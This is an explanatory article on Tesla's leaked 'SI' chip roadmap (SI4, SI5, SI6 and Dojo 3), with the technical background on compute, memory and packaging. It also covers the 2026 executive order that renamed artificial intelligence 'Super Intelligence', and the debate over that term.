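# Tesla's November 2026 chip roadmap: the SI accelerators and Dojo 3

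## What did Tesla show in November 2026?

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, designs its own artificial intelligence chips and has outside factories, called foundries, make them. One line of chips does inference, which means running neural networks that are already trained, in cars and robots. A separate line, Dojo, does the training. Slides that became public in early November 2026 describe the next chips in both lines. They also use new names for the inference chips, SI4, SI5 and SI6, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Tesla had previously called these chips AI4 (originally HW4), AI5 and AI6.

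Anton Shilov described the slides on 6 November in the Tom's Hardware article *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Tesla expects SI6 to have 80 times the compute of SI4, the chip in its present cars. Tesla has never published SI4's compute, so SI6's can't be calculated from that figure. The first Dojo relied on fast memory inside its processors. The new Dojo chip, called D3 or Dojo 3, instead combines several smaller pieces of silicon with stacks of memory.

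Two sites retold the report in some detail over the next two days, ServerNews in Russian (*Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3*, 2026) and 快科技 in Chinese (*特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出*, 2026). According to ServerNews, Tesla described D3 as optimised for space, training and scale, but gave no compute, memory capacity, manufacturing process or date for it. ServerNews translates "space" as the room the system takes up, and supposes that D3 will also suit conditions in orbit. Shilov took the word to mean outer space and put that in his headline.

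### Where the slides come from

It is unclear where the slides came from or who first put them online. Shilov writes that Tesla "has disclosed" the roadmap, and Tom's Hardware credits the picture to Tesla. He also embeds a social-media post whose writer was surprised to find the SI names "in this latest presentation", so someone presumably gave a talk, but neither retelling names an event or a speaker. As of early December, Tesla was not known to have confirmed the slides. 快科技 is more cautious than Tom's Hardware, describing the roadmap as leaked in its headline and referring at one point in its text to an "alleged" Tesla slide.

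快科技 uses that word when correcting a mistake. The slide puts SI4 in the 5-nanometre class, but 快科技 says Samsung makes it in the 7-nanometre class. Tesla has been fitting the chip to cars for years and ought to know how Samsung makes it, so the mistake counts against the slides. It counts only a little, because presentations often contain such mistakes.

Most of the rest agrees with what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had already said in public. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* gives Musk's figure of a 40-fold gain for SI5, which matches the accounts of the slides. In June, IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026) reported Musk's earlier remark that SI6 would double SI5, which would imply an 80-fold gain. IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026) noted that Tesla's owner's manuals already used the name "SI Computer" in October, though Tesla had not announced a renaming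 by then.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an outsider could have put together most of the SI5 and SI6 entries from Musk's remarks. The description of D3 has the least support, and ServerNews and 快科技 add no independent support for it, since both draw on Tom's Hardware. Musk discussed chips at Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December, but IT之家's account of his remarks, *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), contains neither the slides nor the 80-fold figure. The slides are probably Tesla's own, but they remain unconfirmed.

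### The four chips

In the table, "slide" marks what the coverage attributes to Tesla's slides, and "estimate" marks a journalist's own estimate. "Report" marks facts from other reporting and facts that the coverage gives without attributing them to the slides.

| Chip | Purpose | Foundry and process | Package | Memory | Stated gain over SI4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI4 | Inference; present baseline for Tesla's driving software (slide) | Samsung (report); 5 nm class (slide), corrected to 7 nm class (report) | Ordinary single-chip package (report) | 16 GB (estimate) | Baseline (slide) |
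| SI5 | Inference (slide) | TSMC, 3 nm class, and Samsung, 2 nm class (slide) | Multi-chip module (slide) | 6 times SI4 (slide), hence 96 GB (estimate); 72 GB (report) | 40 times (slide) |
| SI6 | Inference (slide) | Samsung (report); 2 nm class (slide) | Multi-chip module (slide) | 8 or 9 times SI4 (slide), hence 144 GB (estimate); 144 GB (report) | 80 times (slide) |
| D3 | Training (slide) | None on the slide; Samsung (report) | Chiplets, with 2.5D and 3D stacking (slide) | Stacked HBM, no capacity (slide) | None |

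The reported memory figures are not quite consistent. 快科技 gives SI6 nine times the memory of SI4 in one paragraph and eight times in another, while ServerNews gives nine. If SI4 has 16 GB, which is a guess, nine times is 144 GB and eight times is 128 GB. A separate report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), supports nine. It says that Musk had just cut the planned memory of both coming chips by a third, to 72 GB for SI5 and 144 GB for SI6. But 72 GB is four and a half times 16 GB, not six times as on the slide. Either the slide has an old number or the 16 GB guess for SI4 is wrong.

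The only lead on D3's manufacture is an earlier report, *Intel wins Tesla Dojo 3 packaging contract in dual-supplier strategy*, according to which Samsung produces the silicon and Intel assembles it.

### Accelerators, training and inference

A chip stores a neural network mostly as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running the network means multiplying the input by these weights, adding up the products, and passing the sums to the next layer, which repeats the process. An ordinary processor can do this, but it uses much of its silicon to handle all kinds of instructions in any order. An AI accelerator uses most of that area for circuits that multiply and add in bulk.

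Training finds a network's weights. The chip runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The chip has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, and large networks need many chips that constantly exchange results. Inference only runs the network forwards and doesn't change the weights. The difficulty in a car is producing every output within a fraction of a second on the power the car can spare.

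SI5 belongs to the inference line, but Musk named Tesla's training clusters among its first destinations, alongside the Optimus humanoid robots, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026).

### Operations per second

Chipmakers rate accelerators by the maximum number of multiplications and additions they can perform per second. One TOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one POPS is a thousand TOPS. The corresponding units for floating-point numbers are teraflops and petaflops.

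Such a rating means nothing without the number format, the number of bits used to represent each number, which is unknown for SI6. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, but four bits can represent only 16. A circuit that multiplies four-bit numbers is much smaller than one for eight-bit numbers, so more of them fit on the same silicon, and each number takes half the time to fetch. The arithmetic is less precise, however, which some networks tolerate better than others. 快科技 reports that Nvidia's current data-centre chip, Rubin, reaches 50 petaflops for inference in a four-bit format and 17.5 petaflops with six or eight bits. A company could therefore advertise a nearly threefold gain without changing the chip, by quoting its four-bit rating instead of its eight-bit one.

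"Performance" is an even less precise term. According to 快科技, Musk's 40-fold gain for SI5 comes from multiplying an eightfold increase in computing power, the only part that measures operations per second, by a fivefold gain from tailoring the chip to Tesla's software.

Much of the growth in operations comes from finer manufacturing. A process node, such as "7 nm class" or "2 nm class", is a generation of factory technology. Newer generations pack more transistors into the same area and use less energy for each operation, but the nanometre figure no longer measures anything in particular. In July a Tesla enthusiast claimed on social media that SI5's transistors were 3.5 times smaller than SI4's. Basenor's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process* (2026) pointed out that this was just seven divided by two, a ratio of marketing labels. Samsung and TSMC, which compete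 with each other, also chose their own names for the 2 nm class and 3 nm class processes used for the two versions of SI5, so the names alone don't show that Samsung's version is denser.

### Memory capacity and bandwidth

The chip has to store a network's weights while it runs, and large networks need separate memory chips for this. Memory capacity limits the size of the network. At eight bits per weight, 16 GB holds at most 16 billion weights, and at four bits 32 billion. In June 2026 IT之家 wrote that Tesla's driving software had already used up SI4's memory. According to IT之家, the version Tesla released in November has about ten times the parameters of its predecessor and still runs on SI4, so the limit was evidently somewhat flexible.

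Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move to and from this memory per second. It often matters more than arithmetic speed. In a made-up example, a network has 2 billion eight-bit weights, which take up 2 GB, and applies each weight in 1,000 places in a camera image. Each application takes one multiplication and one addition, so an image needs 4 trillion operations. A chip rated at 500 TOPS can do them in 8 milliseconds, but if its memory delivers 200 GB per second, fetching the weights takes 10 milliseconds. The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the image takes 10 milliseconds, and the arithmetic circuits are idle for a fifth of that time.

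If the chip had eight times the raw compute but the same memory bandwidth, the calculation would take 1 millisecond, but the result would still take 10 because the weights would take that long to arrive. With five times the bandwidth as well, the weights would arrive in 2 milliseconds, making the chip five times as fast as the original. Briefly's *Elon Musk reveals new information on Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving* lists these gains in compute and bandwidth for SI5. A network that reuses each weight more often would get closer to the eightfold gain, while one that uses each weight only once or twice would stay at five.

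Engineers can ease this bottleneck by adding wires or by sending data faster over each one. Tech and Business says SI5 has 12 memory packages, which suggests 384 data wires, and estimates a bandwidth between 768 GB and 1,536 GB per second. That works out to 16 to 32 billion bits per second on each wire, which is typical of GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards. But HardverFokusz.hu reports that SI5 uses LPDDR5, the memory used in phones and laptops. LPDDR5 uses less power but sends data more slowly over each wire, so if that report is right, the bandwidth estimate is probably too high.

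Another remedy is to keep data on the processor, in SRAM. SRAM returns data almost at once, but it needs about six transistors per bit, so even a large chip has room for little of it. According to ServerNews, an assembly of 25 D1 chips in the first Dojo had 11 GB of SRAM, or 440 MB per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* notes that the assembly had no other memory directly attached. SI6 is to combine the two approaches. IT之家 reported that about half of its computing blocks will have their own SRAM, so that they need not wait for main memory.

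High-bandwidth memory (HBM) lies in between. It consists of several memory chips stacked right beside the processor, where the connections can be very short and numerous. A single stack has at least 1,024 data wires, while SI5 seems to have 384 in total. HBM holds far more than SRAM but costs much more than the memory in a phone or graphics card. 快科技 thinks SI6 is unlikely to use HBM. Other companies go further and put memory directly under the processor. The startup d-Matrix does this in its Raptor chip to speed up inference (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*).

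### From a single chip to chiplets

A die, or bare piece of silicon, is too delicate to mount directly on a circuit board, and its contacts are too fine, so the manufacturer puts it in a package. SI4 uses an ordinary package, in which one die lies face down on a small base plate that spreads its contacts out to a grid of solder balls underneath. The memory sits elsewhere on the board.

A multi-chip module puts several chips on one base plate. The photograph of SI5 in Mujtaba's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures* shows one large die in the middle, which does all the computing, and 12 memory modules around it. This layout places the memory closer to the processor than a circuit board would, while the base plate stays fairly cheap.

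Chiplet designs split the processor itself into smaller dies. Foundries can expose only about 8 square centimetres of silicon at once, and large dies also fail more often. If a factory leaves an average of one defect per 10 square centimetres, scattered at random, and any defect ruins a die, then about 45 per cent of 8-square-centimetre dies will have no defects, compared with 67 per cent of dies half that size. The manufacturer can also test the smaller dies before joining them. Tech and Business reports that Musk has said SI5's design fits on half of the largest printable area, so it can do without chiplets. A training processor would gain more from them, because putting more compute in one package reduces traffic between packages.

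The pieces then have to exchange data almost as if they were still one die, so they need much finer wiring than an ordinary base plate has. In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on a layer of silicon that carries this wiring, or over small silicon bridges, as in the Intel technique that the earlier report links to D3. In 3D packaging, the dies are stacked. According to the slides, D3 uses both, along with HBM. The first Dojo already combined many dies in a package the size of a silicon wafer, so the larger change in D3 is the memory.

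## Why are the chips now called "SI"?

The name comes from a vocabulary change that President Donald Trump ordered for the US government on 29 September 2026. The order does not apply to Tesla, but Musk adopted the term for his companies within days, and Tesla was using it in its owner's manuals before the chip slides became public.

### The executive order

Trump tried out the name about a week earlier, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) quotes him as announcing that all United States documents would switch to "the much more accurate term 'super' as opposed to artificial". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, on whether they preferred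 "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies, and it cannot change laws passed by Congress. The White House published Executive Order 14434 as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley Rein three days later, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words until they are amended.

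The order does not apply to Congress, the states or private companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Newsweek reported this on 6 December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The order defines SI as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The definition isn't limited to new or especially capable systems, and it covers an email filter that predicts which messages are spam. It also covers the networks that steer a Tesla, so "SI" is a correct but uninformative label, in the government's sense, for a chip that runs them.

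Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition of SI for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Wiley Rein expects the draft to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. Those policy aims leave open which systems would count as SI. The 60 days ran out on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a draft by then, and he could have done so without publishing it. Eight days after the deadline, Giella was still using the definition borrowed from the old law to explain the government's term.

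Congress would have to approve any new legal definition, and its approval may be hard to get. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote on 1 December that starting next year, Congress would not call artificial intelligence SI. He made an exception for a leading language model that is "close to" super intelligence or past it.

### How agencies follow it

Giella finds that officials have mostly complied, but that several large departments use both terms, sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme for securing the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, such as AI-extended Interfacial Separations. The researchers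 probably chose these names before the order, and the department could hardly rename their projects in a press release.

The State Department's lapse is harder to excuse, because its instructions had gone further than most. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on 20 October that an internal cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. By early October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, had only announced that it was working on the change. Even the web page of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces the new term, has the menu entry "Lead the World in AI".

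Wiley Rein raises a more practical problem, which is that the terminology in federal documents may diverge from that in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance rules, all of which use the term "AI". A company subject to both federal and California rules already has to deal with two official names for the same thing.

### Musk takes up the term

Musk was with Trump outside the White House on the day of the signing. Stanciuc writes that Trump posted two pages of the document online, and that the second was signed by Trump and six technology executives, including Musk. An executive order needs only the president's signature. Nextgov, which published DiMolfetta and Heckman, reported that the White House had unveiled an accord with the industry alongside the order, so the executives may have signed that accord.

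Five days later Musk posted "No more AI" on X, his social network, and added that SI was better, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). When a user then asked about renaming SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence unit of his rocket company SpaceX, to SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters reported that he gave no timetable and that the unit's X account still had its old name that day. The unit had only recently acquired that name. Musk had folded his company xAI into SpaceX just months before, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

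Tesla followed, and by 9 October it had renamed its AI account on X from TeslaAI to TeslaSI. Imperatrice (2026), in *TeslaAI change de nom*, took this as a sign that Trump's vocabulary was gaining ground among private companies.

Musk's stated reason was that SI is the better term. IT之家 infers that he is following the government's lead, although his relations with Trump had at times been tense. The dates support this, since the first of these changes came within a week after Trump's order. There may also be a commercial reason, as Wiley Rein expects agencies to use the new term in their requests for bids, and SpaceX does a great deal of government work. This is a guess, and it fits SpaceX better than Tesla, which sells mainly to the public. Trump has also called people who still use the term artificial intelligence "the enemy", which may have encouraged some executives to switch.

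### From the manuals to the chips

Tesla often renames its hardware, and "AI" was also a recent label. The company used to name its car computers by hardware generation, as with HW3 and HW4. According to IT之家, Tesla later renamed HW4 to AI4 to reflect a design optimised for AI work, while HW3 kept its name because Tesla had not originally designed it around such work. The next generation was first called Hardware 5, but Musk was calling it "AI 5" by the time of a shareholder meeting covered in Singh's *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0*.

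Drivers saw a different name for the computer in the car, "FSD Computer", after Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In early 2026 a software update changed this to "AI Computer". According to the release notes, reproduced on the fan site TeslaMagz, the change "only updates the name of certain features and text in your vehicle". EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (2026) suggested that Tesla
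 dropped the old name because Musk had talked of using parked cars as a distributed computing network, and a name tied to driving no longer fitted those plans. EVXL also noted that HW3 cars had fallen behind on some software features and that a new name would not fix this.

Tesla used the name "AI Computer" for about eight months. On 28 October, IT之家 reported that Tesla had put "SI Computer" into several passages of the manuals for the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck. One sentence from the Model Y manual exists in three nearly identical versions, which differ mainly in the name of the machine that processes the camera images. It is "the Full Self-Driving computer" in one copy of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "the AI computer" in the English text on Tesla's Chinese website, and the SI Computer in the version that IT之家 describes.

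The manuals also use the new name for older computers. A passage on climate control excludes cars with "SI Computer 2.0 or 2.5", formerly called HW2.0 and HW2.5. Tesla had never given those generations an AI name. IT之家 inferred from this what the whole series might be called, including SI5 and SI6 for chips not yet on sale. The slides reported in early November used those two names.

| Original name | Name before October 2026 | SI name | Where the SI name comes from |
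|---|---|---|---|
| HW2.0 and HW2.5 | Unchanged | SI Computer 2.0 and 2.5 | Owner's manuals |
| HW3 | Unchanged | SI3 | IT之家's inference from the manuals |
| HW4 | AI4 | SI4 | IT之家's inference, then the slides |
| Hardware 5 | AI5 | SI5 | IT之家's inference, then the slides |
| AI6 | AI6 | SI6 | IT之家's inference, then the slides |

So the renaming had begun before November, and the slides extended it to the chips. An outsider who had read about the manuals could have guessed the new names, so they are weak evidence that the slides are genuine.

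The old names are still in use. On 22 November, TecStudio's *Tesla mantém carros no AI4 enquanto direciona chip AI5 ao robô Optimus* (2026) reported Musk as saying that Tesla's cars would stay with AI4 and that AI5 would go to the company's robot. TecStudio paraphrases him in Portuguese, so the site may have chosen the names itself. But IT之家's account of his remarks to shareholders in early December also uses AI4 and AI5.

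### What superintelligence usually means

Researchers and AI companies were using "superintelligence" long before Trump's order, for something that does not yet exist or is at most just emerging. Giella writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic define it somewhat differently, but that it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, gave her a common definition: intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

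Under that definition, a chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. A system that could do every office job as well as an average employee would not qualify either, because it would not surpass the best people in any of those jobs.

Tesla's car computers fall far short of this. They run software for one task, and the manual page that describes the computer also warns drivers that they may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. According to IT之家, Tesla has confirmed that HW3 cannot support self-driving without a human supervisor, yet HW3 would become SI3 under the new scheme. The letters can't be a measure of ability, whatever they stand for, if they apply to both that computer and SI6.

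Renaming the chips did not change their hardware. Musk gave his performance figures for SI5 and SI6 when they were still called AI5 and AI6. If Tesla one day runs a superintelligent system on SI6, it will be because of the network and the number of chips running it, not the new name.

### The argument over the word

The White House argues that the old name no longer fits the technology. In a passage that Giella quotes, the order says today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It says they help people achieve what was previously impossible in science and medicine, and that as they improve they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". On 4 December, Trump said, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

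"Artificial intelligence" is an old term. As Stanciuc recalls, John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, long before anything like the systems of 2026 existed. But "artificial" means that people made the thing, and sets no limit on how capable it can be. Trump is right that the word can also suggest a fake. "Super" is flawed too, because it is a claim about ability, and the order's definition requires agencies to make that claim for the weakest systems as well as the strongest.

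Zidkia defends the term more carefully. He thinks the industry is moving from specialised programs towards more versatile ones, and that the new term "acknowledges the direction" of that movement without creating a revolution itself. This would justify using the word to name a goal, which may be how Musk means it in a company's name. The word is less suited to a computer that has been in cars for years.

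The main objection is that the word was already in use for something people seriously worry about. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon, and that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of one a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The federal definition of SI also covers spam filters and other software that has existed for decades. Nobody is likely to think Wang or Sanders means such software, but if officials hear the term used this broadly every day, they may no longer be able to tell whether a "super intelligence" risk concerns a faulty chatbot or a system that no one could switch off.

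Spelling does something to distinguish the two meanings, since the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and Trump writes it as two, with capitals. But the difference disappears in speech, and writers don't keep to it. Lieu, who wants to reserve the term for systems that merit it, spells it as two words, while the headline of Giella's article calls Trump's version "superintelligence". Lieu's proposal to keep calling the general technology "artificial intelligence" therefore makes sense, because it would leave the stronger term, however it is spelled, for the systems that Wang and Sanders have in mind.

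## How do SI4 and SI5 work, and how large is the step between them?

SI5 probably has eight to ten times SI4's raw computing power and six times its memory. Musk's figures of 40 and 50 times seem to describe the best cases, in which SI5 also needs fewer steps than SI4 to do the same job. A whole network would gain less, and one limited mainly by how fast data arrives from memory might gain much less. Tesla has published no measurements of either chip, so this comparison is based on Musk's remarks, a photograph and calculation.

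### SI4 as the baseline

SI4 uses several kinds of circuit to process camera images. Each pixel of a camera sensor measures brightness behind a red, green or blue filter. An image signal processor turns these readings into a full-colour picture and reduces noise. Neural network accelerators then run the driving network on the picture. General-purpose processor cores run the ordinary software around the network, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle parallel work that doesn't suit the accelerators.

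A chip's TOPS (trillion operations per second) rating counts only the accelerators. Tesla explained the rating of HW3, SI4's predecessor, in 2019. HW3 has two accelerators, each with a grid of 96 by 96 circuits that multiply two eight-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. Each of the 9,216 circuits in a grid does two operations per clock cycle, at two billion cycles per second, so one accelerator performs about 37 trillion operations per second and the chip about 74 trillion. Tesla's official figure is 72 TOPS.

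Tesla has released no such details for SI4. 快科技 estimates its rating from Musk's remark that SI4 is three to eight times as powerful as HW3. HW3 is rated at 72 TOPS, so SI4 would be between 216 and 576 TOPS. It could be below 216 TOPS if Musk's "powerful" also covered faster memory or better software.

SI4's 16 GB of memory is better supported. 快科技 only presumes the figure, but Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reports that Musk gave it on an earnings call in April. He was describing an upgrade that would double the memory from 16 GB to 32 GB per chip, or 64 GB for the whole computer, so a car has two SI4 chips. 快科技 also presumes that the memory is GDDR6 graphics memory.

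The slide labels SI4 as a 5 nm chip, but 快科技 says it is in the 7 nm class. If so, the move to SI5 is a larger step in manufacturing technology than the slide suggests, and more of SI5's gain could come from denser silicon.

### What Tesla left out of SI5

On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk said Tesla had removed the traditional GPU and the image signal processor from SI5's design, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said the GPU was redundant because the new chip "basically is a GPU", but he didn't say what would replace the image signal processor. The network could learn to work from the sensor's raw readings, or the accelerators could convert those readings into images.

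These removals let the design fit on half of the largest printable area, or about 4 square centimetres. Musk said this still left a good margin for the wiring from the memory to Tesla's accelerators, the Arm processor cores and the blocks that connect the chip to other devices.

Leaving out blocks also saves wiring inside the chip. Musk compared the connections between blocks to highways, which designers have to make very wide if they don't know how much data will travel along each. Ten blocks can form 45 pairs and eight only 28, so removing a fifth of the blocks removes more than a third of the possible connections. Real chips don't connect every pair, but leaving out blocks still saves more area than the blocks themselves would take up.

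Musk argued that Tesla can do this because its chips have one customer, whereas Nvidia has to satisfy many customers with different requirements. Tesla's networks are also fairly small, which Musk put at less than 10 per cent of the size of Grok, the language model of his company xAI, and perhaps closer to 5 per cent. The disadvantage is that Tesla has to predict what its software will need, because a chip takes years to reach production and then stays in a machine for years more. If researchers develop a kind of network that relies on operations SI5 handles poorly, Tesla can't put the missing circuits back.

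The first photograph of SI5, which Musk posted in April 2026, fits his description. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* describes a fairly small die and an organic base plate. Such a plate is a resin-based board, which is cheaper than the silicon layer that HBM usually needs. The 12 memory packages come from the Korean manufacturer SK hynix and carry standard product markings, so Tesla apparently didn't need to order a special type.

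### How much power SI5 uses

快科技 puts SI5's expected power consumption at 250 to 800 watts, depending on the application, which is a very wide range for one chip. Differences in clock speed might explain it. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage too, so as a rule of thumb, power grows with the cube of the clock speed. A chip using 3.2 times the power would therefore run only about one and a half times as fast. The upper figure might instead belong to a module with two chips. Mujtaba reports that Tesla plans a version with one processor to rival Nvidia's Hopper generation, and one with two to rival the later Blackwell generation.

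Musk also told investors that SI5 might be the best AI chip per watt by a factor of two or three, and per dollar by a factor of ten, though he added that Tesla still had to make it at scale. The per-watt claim is plausible at the lower end of the power range. Mujtaba gives SI5 close to 2,500 TOPS, and HardverFokusz.hu 2,000 to 2,500, though neither states the number format. Nvidia rates its H100, a Hopper chip, at about 1,980 TOPS with eight-bit numbers and up to 700 watts, or 2.8 TOPS per watt. If SI5 reaches 2,000 to 2,500 eight-bit TOPS on 250 watts, that is 8 to 10 TOPS per watt, roughly three times as much. If it needs 800 watts, it has no clear advantage. Nvidia has released two newer generations since Hopper, so a lead over the H100 would no longer make SI5 the best.

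### Where the factor of 40 comes from

On the October 2025 call, Musk qualified the 40-fold figure with "by some metrics". Later in the call he repeated the figure, then gave a more cautious one: "safely, it's a 10x improvement".

The 40-fold figure is the eightfold gain in raw compute multiplied by the fivefold gain from tailoring the chip to Tesla's software. 快科技 attributes the eightfold gain to denser manufacturing and more execution units. Musk told investors that the tailoring meant designing the hardware to address "pain points" in the software.

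Softmax, an operation in most current networks, shows how this could work. It turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, for example to decide how much attention each part of an image deserves. The chip has to raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, add up the results, and divide each result by the total. A grid of multipliers can't calculate these powers directly, so a chip without a special circuit has to approximate them through a series of multiplications and additions. If this took 20 steps on SI4 and four on SI5, the fivefold reduction in steps combined with eight times the raw compute would make SI5 40 times as fast. A plain multiplication takes one step on either chip, so it would run only eight times as fast on SI5.

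A network's overall speedup depends on how much time it spends on each kind of work. In another made-up example, SI4 takes 100 milliseconds for a calculation, spending 60 on plain multiplications and additions, 30 on operations like softmax and 10 on waiting for memory. SI5 cuts the first part eightfold to 7.5 milliseconds and the second 40-fold to 0.75. If its memory is five times as fast, the wait shrinks to 2 milliseconds. The total is then 10.25 milliseconds, so the network runs about ten times as fast. If SI4 had instead spent 85 milliseconds on plain arithmetic and only 5 on operations like softmax, the speedup would be slightly under eightfold. A network would run 40 times as fast only if it did nothing but the operations that speed up most.

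快科技 estimates 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5 by multiplying its SI4 estimate by 40. This overstates the figure, because the fivefold part of the gain comes from needing fewer operations, which doesn't increase how many the chip performs per second. Only the remaining factor of eight should count, which gives 1,728 to 4,608 TOPS.

Musk's comparisons with Nvidia chips support the lower range. Nvidia rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 4,500 TOPS with eight-bit numbers. At 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS each, two SI5 chips would roughly match a B200 and one would match an H100, as Musk says. A single SI5 with 8,640 TOPS or more would be nearly twice as fast as a B200, so two would hardly be needed to match it.

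SI4's throughput can also be estimated from the 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS reported for SI5. Dividing by eight gives 250 to 313 TOPS, and dividing by ten, Musk's more recent figure for the raw gain, gives 200 to 250. Both results are near the bottom of 快科技's range or just below it. But neither Mujtaba nor HardverFokusz.hu explains where the SI5 figure comes from. If it was calculated by multiplying a guess for SI4 by eight, dividing it by eight only gives back that guess.

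### From 40 times to 50 times

Musk's figures for the step from SI4 to SI5 have grown since he first gave them. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he spoke of eight times the compute and nine times the memory, according to IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026). In April 2026, according to TechRadar, he said that one SI5 had five times the compute of two SI4 chips, or ten times that of one SI4. Tesla repeated the tenfold figure on this year's third-quarter earnings call, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). By late November, EconoTimes reports, Musk was projecting an overall gain of up to 50-fold, depending on the task, if Tesla designs the chip and the software to fit each other.

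| Occasion | Raw compute per chip, against SI4 | Overall performance, against SI4 |
|---|---|---|
| All-In Summit | 8 times | 40 times by some metrics |
| Earnings call, October 2025 | Not stated separately | 40 times by some metrics, "safely" 10 times |
| First sample, April 2026 | 10 times | 40 times |
| Third-quarter earnings call, 2026 | About 10 times | Not reported |
| November 2026 | About 10 times | Up to 50 times, depending on the task |

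The increase from 40 to 50 seems to come entirely from the raw compute multiple, which rose from eight to ten, while the gain from tailoring the chip to the software stayed at a factor of five. It isn't clear why the raw figure rose. The finished chip may run at a higher clock speed than Tesla first planned, or Musk may have rounded differently. Faisal also quotes him as calling SI5 roughly 12 times more powerful than SI4, without saying what that number covers.

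The April comparison is the most useful for a car. The present computer has two SI4 chips, so replacing them with a single SI5 would give five times the raw compute. A tenfold gain for the whole computer would take two SI5 chips, with twice the memory and power consumption of one.

Part of the gain from combining chip and software doesn't require a new chip. Business Today's *Musk praises Tesla AI leap enabling 8-bit chips to deliver 32-bit intelligence* (2026) describes how Tesla trains its networks to work within the limits of eight-bit hardware from the start. Compressing a finished network into eight bits usually reduces its accuracy, because it has learned to rely on finer distinctions. If the rounding is applied during training, the network can learn weights that still work after it.

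Tesla also uses logarithms for sound, so that low-precision hardware can detect both faint and loud sirens. Eight bits provide 256 levels. If they are evenly spaced, the loudest sound can be at most 255 times as strong as the faintest one that registers. If each level is instead 6 per cent above the one before, they cover a range of almost three million to one. Business Today links these techniques to SI5, but they would help any eight-bit chip, so they aren't an advantage of SI5 over SI4 if SI4 already uses them.

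### How fast SI5 can read its memory

Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. Tom's Hardware estimated 768 to 1,536 GB per second for SI5 by assuming that its 12 memory packages are graphics memory with 32 data wires each. At 16 billion bits per second each, the 384 wires carry 6,144 billion bits per second, which is 768 GB per second at eight bits per byte. Doubling the speed of each wire gives the higher figure.

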